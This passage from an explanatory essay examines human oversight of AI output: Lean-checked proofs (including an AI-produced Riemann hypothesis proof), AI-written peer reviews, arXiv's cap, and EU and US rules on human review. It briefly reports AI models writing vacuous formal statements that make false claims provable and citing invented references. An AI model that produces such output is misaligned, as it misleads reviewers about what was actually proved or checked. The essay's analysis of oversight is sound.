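A further test could help settle this. Some volunteers would spend two days studying a contribution they had not worked on, then answer questions as if they had approved it. If the auditors passed most of these volunteers, the method would be measuring last-minute preparation rather than understanding at the time of approval. The stop rule would need a separate test, because the proposed trial has no binding restrictions and can't show whether a company would delay a valuable release.

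## Mathematical proofs and scientific papers

Bodkin and colleagues would stop a release if nobody at the company understood the work behind it. Mathematicians, however, now accept a famous result that nobody fully understands, because computers have checked every step. They can do this because a formal proof contains everything a machine needs to check it. Most scientific papers lack some of this information, so they have to wait for human review.

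### How Lean checks a proof

A published proof leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, so checking it takes an expert's time. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, reduces the need for such checks. It works roughly like this:

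1. Someone writes the statement of a theorem in Lean, using definitions from a library. Experts check what goes into the main library, Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof.
3. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It rejects the proof if even one step fails.

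Reviewers don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, because a bad proof fails Lean's automated check. People still have to review the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. The assumptions are the easiest to review, since software can list them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns about the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step and everything built on it.

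Statements are harder to check than proofs. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version that refers to natural numbers instead. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

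The opposite mistake is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

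Such mistakes are common when AI writes the statements. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level statements as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original mathematics. So about a third of the statements Lean accepted meant something else.

The kernel could also contain a bug, and Lean has had at least one that could have let a false proof through. Mathematicians guard against this by exporting important proofs and running them through other checkers. In the talk *Lean*, the language's creator lists this option among Lean's main features (de Moura, 2026).

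### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control the distribution of prime numbers. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of it is:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages, at 500 words a page and the average speed for ordinary prose, would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and mathematics takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

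Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria, which divide the work between people and software as follows:

| Question | What people did | What software did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's version | Nothing |
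| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people ran it | Compiled all 175,187 files without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file | Two programs compared it with the theorem in the proof |
| Is the proof valid? | Programmers wrote several independent checkers | The checkers accepted the exported proof |

The last check was the largest and took the least human time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three. A person reading one line a second without sleep would have needed 197 days.

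Several proof checkers give more protection than several language models would. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so they are less likely to share a mistake. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The checkers also read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

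Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, another mathematician, both ran their checks with Claude Code, so the same family of models helped to find the proof and to organise the checks. The verdict came from the checkers, however, and others got the same result by running them again. The overlap would be a serious weakness if Claude had given the verdict itself.

People had to read only the statements of the proof's five theorems, which take up twenty-odd lines, or about one line in every 800,000, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Only the line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib. Alpöge's release supplied its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions, so fewer people had examined them beforehand. In two of these, replacing "greater than zero" with "at least zero" would make the statement false, so that particular slip would have blocked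 the proof.

The twenty lines also depend on Mathlib's definitions, which are far longer. But people had already reviewed those definitions, and every later theorem can use them without another review.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records in its entry for the next day that six checkers accepted it after five hours. The five statements were identical to the original ones, so nobody had to review them again. Further versions with the same statements would also have given people nothing new to read, because they had reviewed the specification instead of the output.

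A proof in ordinary prose gets no such verdict. At about the same time, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. AI readers can quickly point out possible gaps in such a draft, but even if they found none, the proof could still be wrong.

### Correct but not yet understood

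Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof for human readers, with help from three companies' AI tools. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long. It derived the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it did not prove, and listed what remained to be written up. The checkers confirmed the result in minutes, but according to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the proof's ideas.

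Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised this problem two months earlier, on 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark because they saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

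Their objection doesn't cast doubt on any proof that Lean has checked. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, such as an engineer who uses it to show that a program always finishes, loses very little if nobody can explain the proof. A number theorist loses more, because the ideas in a proof often help solve other problems. A company that measures its progress by counting theorems has little reason to pay for the explanation.

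A formal proof can be a good starting point for understanding, though. The team that produced the 76,000-line version also made one of about 300,000 lines that they intended to be readable. People can study either version without worrying that a puzzling step is wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, about six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Only some of the results were in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. A referee who spent one working day on each manuscript would need almost three years to read them all.

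About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena.

The withdrawals by themselves are weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors. All three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of the same mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a manuscript without code, because 55% of them had none. The way Lean works is much better evidence, because its kernel would have rejected a complete formal proof that depended on the wrong sign.

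By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for frontier mathematics. It also notes that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from later in the paper. A reader who assumed that the Lean code always stated the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet applied all the necessary tests to many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

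For most theorems, an expert can read the statement fairly quickly. If each took an hour, one person could read all 290 in about seven weeks. But when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, somebody has to write them and somebody else has to read them. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides.

The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a random mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.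 The proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

AI can also write definitions faster than people can check them, so the volume problem could return in the specifications. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a poorly done one would probably do lasting damage. If a definition in a widely used library were wrong, every theorem that used it would be about the wrong thing.

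### Proofs about software

The same method can show that a program has a particular property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

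The project started from fuzz tests, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then used Rocq, a system similar to Lean, to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

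A proof covers every possible input, whereas fuzzing can only sample them. The number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testers can try only a negligible share.

However, it covers them only for the property in the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits. The proofs apply to 239 places where the tests enter the libraries, and to a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library could satisfy them and still return the wrong answer every time.

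Claude also proved something stronger for one piece of code, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its data format. A proof like this can rule out many wrong answers as well as crashes, but it needs a precise definition of the right answer. Experts proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does exactly what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say the specification took years of expert work before any proof mattered.

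A proof may also concern the wrong program. AI models often translate code into a simpler mathematical description and then prove things about the description. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, nearly all such descriptions were well formed, but only about 46% matched the real code's behaviour. When researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across computers, it essentially gave a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. The library project avoided most of this problem by working from compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs.

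The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof about zlib could still be right, but users would not have been safe from the runtime error.

A company with 10,000 code changes a day could use proofs to rule out some faults in all of them. Its reviewers could then stop looking for those faults and spend more time checking whether the specification describes what users need, which a proof can't establish. Leaving that check to AI would be risky for now, because in another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

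### Papers that wait for people

Naito argues that growing volume overwhelms review, except in fields where a machine can check correctness. His argument still covers most science, because no proof checker can tell whether a chemist contaminated a sample or whether a survey asked the right people. Researchers are also writing more. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before journal review) in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background.

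Some reviewers have responded by letting AI do the review. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated, according to another study that Naito cites. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-generated ones were spread at random, 61% of papers would have received at least one. The 21% estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer from the text who wrote each review.

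An AI-generated review isn't necessarily bad, but an editor who doesn't know which reviews are AI-generated can't allow for AI reviewers' tendency to make the same criticisms. If the person who submitted the review never read the paper, the conference's records also show a human review that didn't happen.

Invented references are clearer evidence of weak checking. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Naito reports that in 2025, about one in 20 papers accepted at NeurIPS, an AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. The reviewers of those papers either didn't look the references up or didn't act on what they found. We can't calculate what share of such papers reviewers missed, because nobody counted how many they rejected. The invented references also don't show that the papers' results were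 wrong.

A reviewer would need most of an hour to look up 50 references at a minute each, but software can do it almost instantly. In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references may be a thing of the past. If they disappear, readers will lose a useful sign that nobody checked a paper carefully. A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is much harder to detect than an invented one.

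### Two papers a month

arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science, doesn't offer full peer review, but its moderators do screen submissions. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. On 1 October 2026 arXiv went further and limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

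Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data isn't enough to conclude that the cap failed.

Doubling in two years means average growth of 2.9% a month, so the trend alone would have brought October's total to about 41,500 papers. The actual figure was about 600 higher, but conference deadlines and university terms can easily move more papers than that from one month to another. The cap's effect depends on how many papers would have arrived without it, which nobody observed. If 44,000 would have arrived, the cap kept out more than 1,800, but if the number was 41,500, it had no visible effect on the total.

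Authors also had little time to adjust. Someone with a third paper ready in October could hold it until November, which would lower October's count without reducing the number of papers. They could also ask a co-author to submit it, which would change only the submitter's name. The cap applies to each person rather than to the total, so about 20,200 people submitting two papers each could have produced all of September's submissions.

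To measure the cap's effect, arXiv could track submitters for about a year before and after the change. It would compare people who used to submit more than two papers a month with people who never did, and count each paper for all its authors so that having a colleague submit it wouldn't look like a reduction. It should also record how long moderators spend on each paper, because they could end up with less time per paper even if the cap slows the growth in submissions.

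## What the law requires of human reviewers

arXiv can change its own rules when papers outgrow its moderators' time, but a welfare office has to follow the law on automated decisions. People often assume that such laws guarantee a human check of every decision. They rarely do. Most of the rules require either a system that people can oversee or a human role in certain kinds of decision. Neither the EU's AI and data-protection laws nor the Pentagon's weapons policy limits how many items one reviewer may handle.

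### Systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are for uses that the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

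- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Overseers must be able to do all of these things, but none of them is a duty to examine every output. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and its preamble refers to overseers judging whether and when to intervene. That fits selective checks better than approval of each item, although one could object that nobody can override a bad decision without having looked at it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of software that decides pay rises. The overseers would make sure that the results stayed within a set level of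 parity, without analysing individual decisions.

Naito argues that Article 14 presumes reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, which overloaded reviewers can't do. This is a fair warning to organisations that plan to comply by having staff click through every output. However, Article 14 doesn't generally require reviewers to approve outputs, so an overloaded organisation could instead check samples, track error rates and stop the system when those rates rise.

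The reference to automation bias offers limited protection because being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. In experiments, even doctors trained in AI followed wrong advice. Inspectors would also struggle to establish whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but whether anyone would press it in time depends on the staff and their workload.

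The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, is responsible for staffing. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time to do the job, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

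### The two-person check

The AI Act imposes a per-item checking duty only for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The duty covers only matches that somebody wants to act on, which keeps the work manageable. If a system scans 10,000 faces and reports 20 matches, staff need to make 40 checks, two for each match. At five minutes per check, this takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the deployer wanted to act on 10,000 matches a day, it would need 278 reviewers, each checking matches for six hours a day.

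Even where the Act requires two people to make a check, it sets no minimum time for it. It also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the two-person requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the most likely users could therefore be exempt from the Act's clearest requirement for human review.

### When these duties begin

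No high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
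| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The requirement to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

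### Human judgement over weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons also focuses on design. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so a duty to approve every target would contradict the definition.

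In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement is not the same as manual control. A commander might decide where a ship's defensive system may operate, for how long and against what kinds of missile, then let it fire by itself, so that one decision could cover a hundred interceptions.

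The directive requires realistic testing. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must also approve a weapon before it is developed and again before it is used. These reviews of the weapon system can be thorough because there are few designs, but they can't establish that a particular building is still a military base.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The duty to review targets in Iran therefore doesn't depend on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which regulates weapons, not software that recommends what to strike. The duty to verify applies to each attack, but an attacker could argue that only a short check was feasible in a fast campaign. The directive is also less secure than a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

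### Decisions about individuals

Europe's main restriction on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is older than the AI Act and already in force. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect.

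European regulators read the article as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

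An organisation can't avoid the ban on solely automated decisions just by having a person sign off on them. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the regulators required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This comes close to requiring meaningful review of each decision, but it applies only if the organisation wants the decision to count as a human one. If an exception to the ban applies, software can decide alone.

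The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and lenders used the scores when deciding whether to offer loans. Both could deny making an automated decision, SCHUFA because it never refused anyone a loan and the lender because it had not produced the score. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

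The judgment therefore covers a score that determines the outcome in practice, even if someone else formally decides. But the court didn't say how often a lender must depart from a score to show independence. A high rate of agreement can't establish whether the lender is independent, because the scores may be accurate.

Regulators enforce the ban. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, following a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the Dutch authority's finding that Uber's software suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed some permanently when ratings stayed low. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it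 would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If those reviews came after a suspension, the driver had already lost income because of a fully automated decision.

A European Commission proposal would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop that change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The existing article applies until the member states and Parliament agree on a new law.

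Britain has loosened its version of the rule. According to Rijo, since 5 February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data such as health records.

### Ten reviewers and 10,000 benefit decisions

Suppose a welfare agency in an EU country uses software to make 10,000 housing benefit decisions a day and employs ten reviewers. If each reviewer does six hours of careful work a day, they can spend an average of 21.6 seconds on each decision. If they spent five minutes on each, they could check 720 a day, about 7% of the total.

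If the agency told the reviewers to approve all 10,000, it would probably still breach Article 22, because nobody can consider all the relevant data about a person's rent, income and household in 21.6 seconds unless the case is trivial. Buying the scores from a contractor wouldn't help if the reviewers drew strongly on them, because the scores could then count as automated decisions.

The agency therefore needs an exception. It has no contract with claimants, and consent means little when someone needs the money for rent. The remaining exception is a national law that authorises automated decisions. Such a law could let the software decide all 10,000 cases while giving claimants the right to have a person reconsider the result. A disability benefit would face stricter conditions, because the software would use health data.

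The reviewers' workload would then depend on how many people complain. If a proper reconsideration takes half an hour, ten reviewers can complete 120 a day. They would keep up if 1% of claimants complained, but if 3% did, the backlog would grow by 180 cases a day. The GDPR generally gives organisations one month to answer requests from people exercising their rights under it, with a possible two-month extension. A deadline limits how long people wait, but it can lead the agency to shorten its reviews.

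The AI Act would add duties from December 2027, or by August 2030 if the system was already in use and its design didn't change significantly. Each rule leaves a different part of the workload undefined:

| Rule | What it would require here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Meaningful human decisions, or a law allowing automation with safeguards | Minutes per decision |
| SCHUFA judgment | The same treatment for scores that reviewers draw on strongly | How much influence counts as "strongly" |
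| AI Act Article 14 | Software that the reviewers can understand, override and stop | The share of decisions they must examine |
| AI Act Article 26 | Competent, trained reviewers with authority and support | The number of reviewers |

The two-person check would not apply, because the agency isn't identifying anyone from biometric data.

With a suitable national law, the ten reviewers could together spend 25 hours a day checking 300 random decisions and 35 hours on 70 complaints. The law could instead let software grant benefits but reserve refusals for people. If 10% of decisions were refusals, the reviewers would have 3.6 minutes for each, ten times as long as if they reviewed every decision. That is still too short for a complicated case, and they would have no time left to check the grants.

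### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they rest on a mistaken belief that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors. A government can then defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing to a person who supposedly controls it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the software. The scholar Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone".

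The argument is convincing when a reviewer has 21.6 seconds per decision. The agency could tell the public that trained staff approve every case, even though those staff could do little to correct the software.

The best argument for keeping human oversight is that people can do much more once a claimant complains. A reviewer who approves a decision in advance usually sees the same file as the software, including any mistakes in it. A claimant can supply what the file lacks, such as a new lease or proof that a job has ended. Abolishing human oversight because advance approval works badly would also remove this way to correct a decision. The Uber case offers another argument, because a legal requirement for real human involvement gave the regulator grounds to punish a company that it believed had none.

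Many errors still draw no complaint. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong and one in five of the people affected complains, reviewers can correct at most 40 of the errors. People who don't complain may not know that software made the decision or understand why they lost. Some errors favour the claimant, who has little reason to report them. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, which should help people contest a decision but doesn't ensure that they will.

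Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before the system goes into use. The welfare agency could gather some of that evidence by planting 100 wrong decisions in a trial and having each reviewer work at the real pace of 1,000 cases a day. If the reviewers stopped only ten of them, the agency would have to find another way to justify the system.
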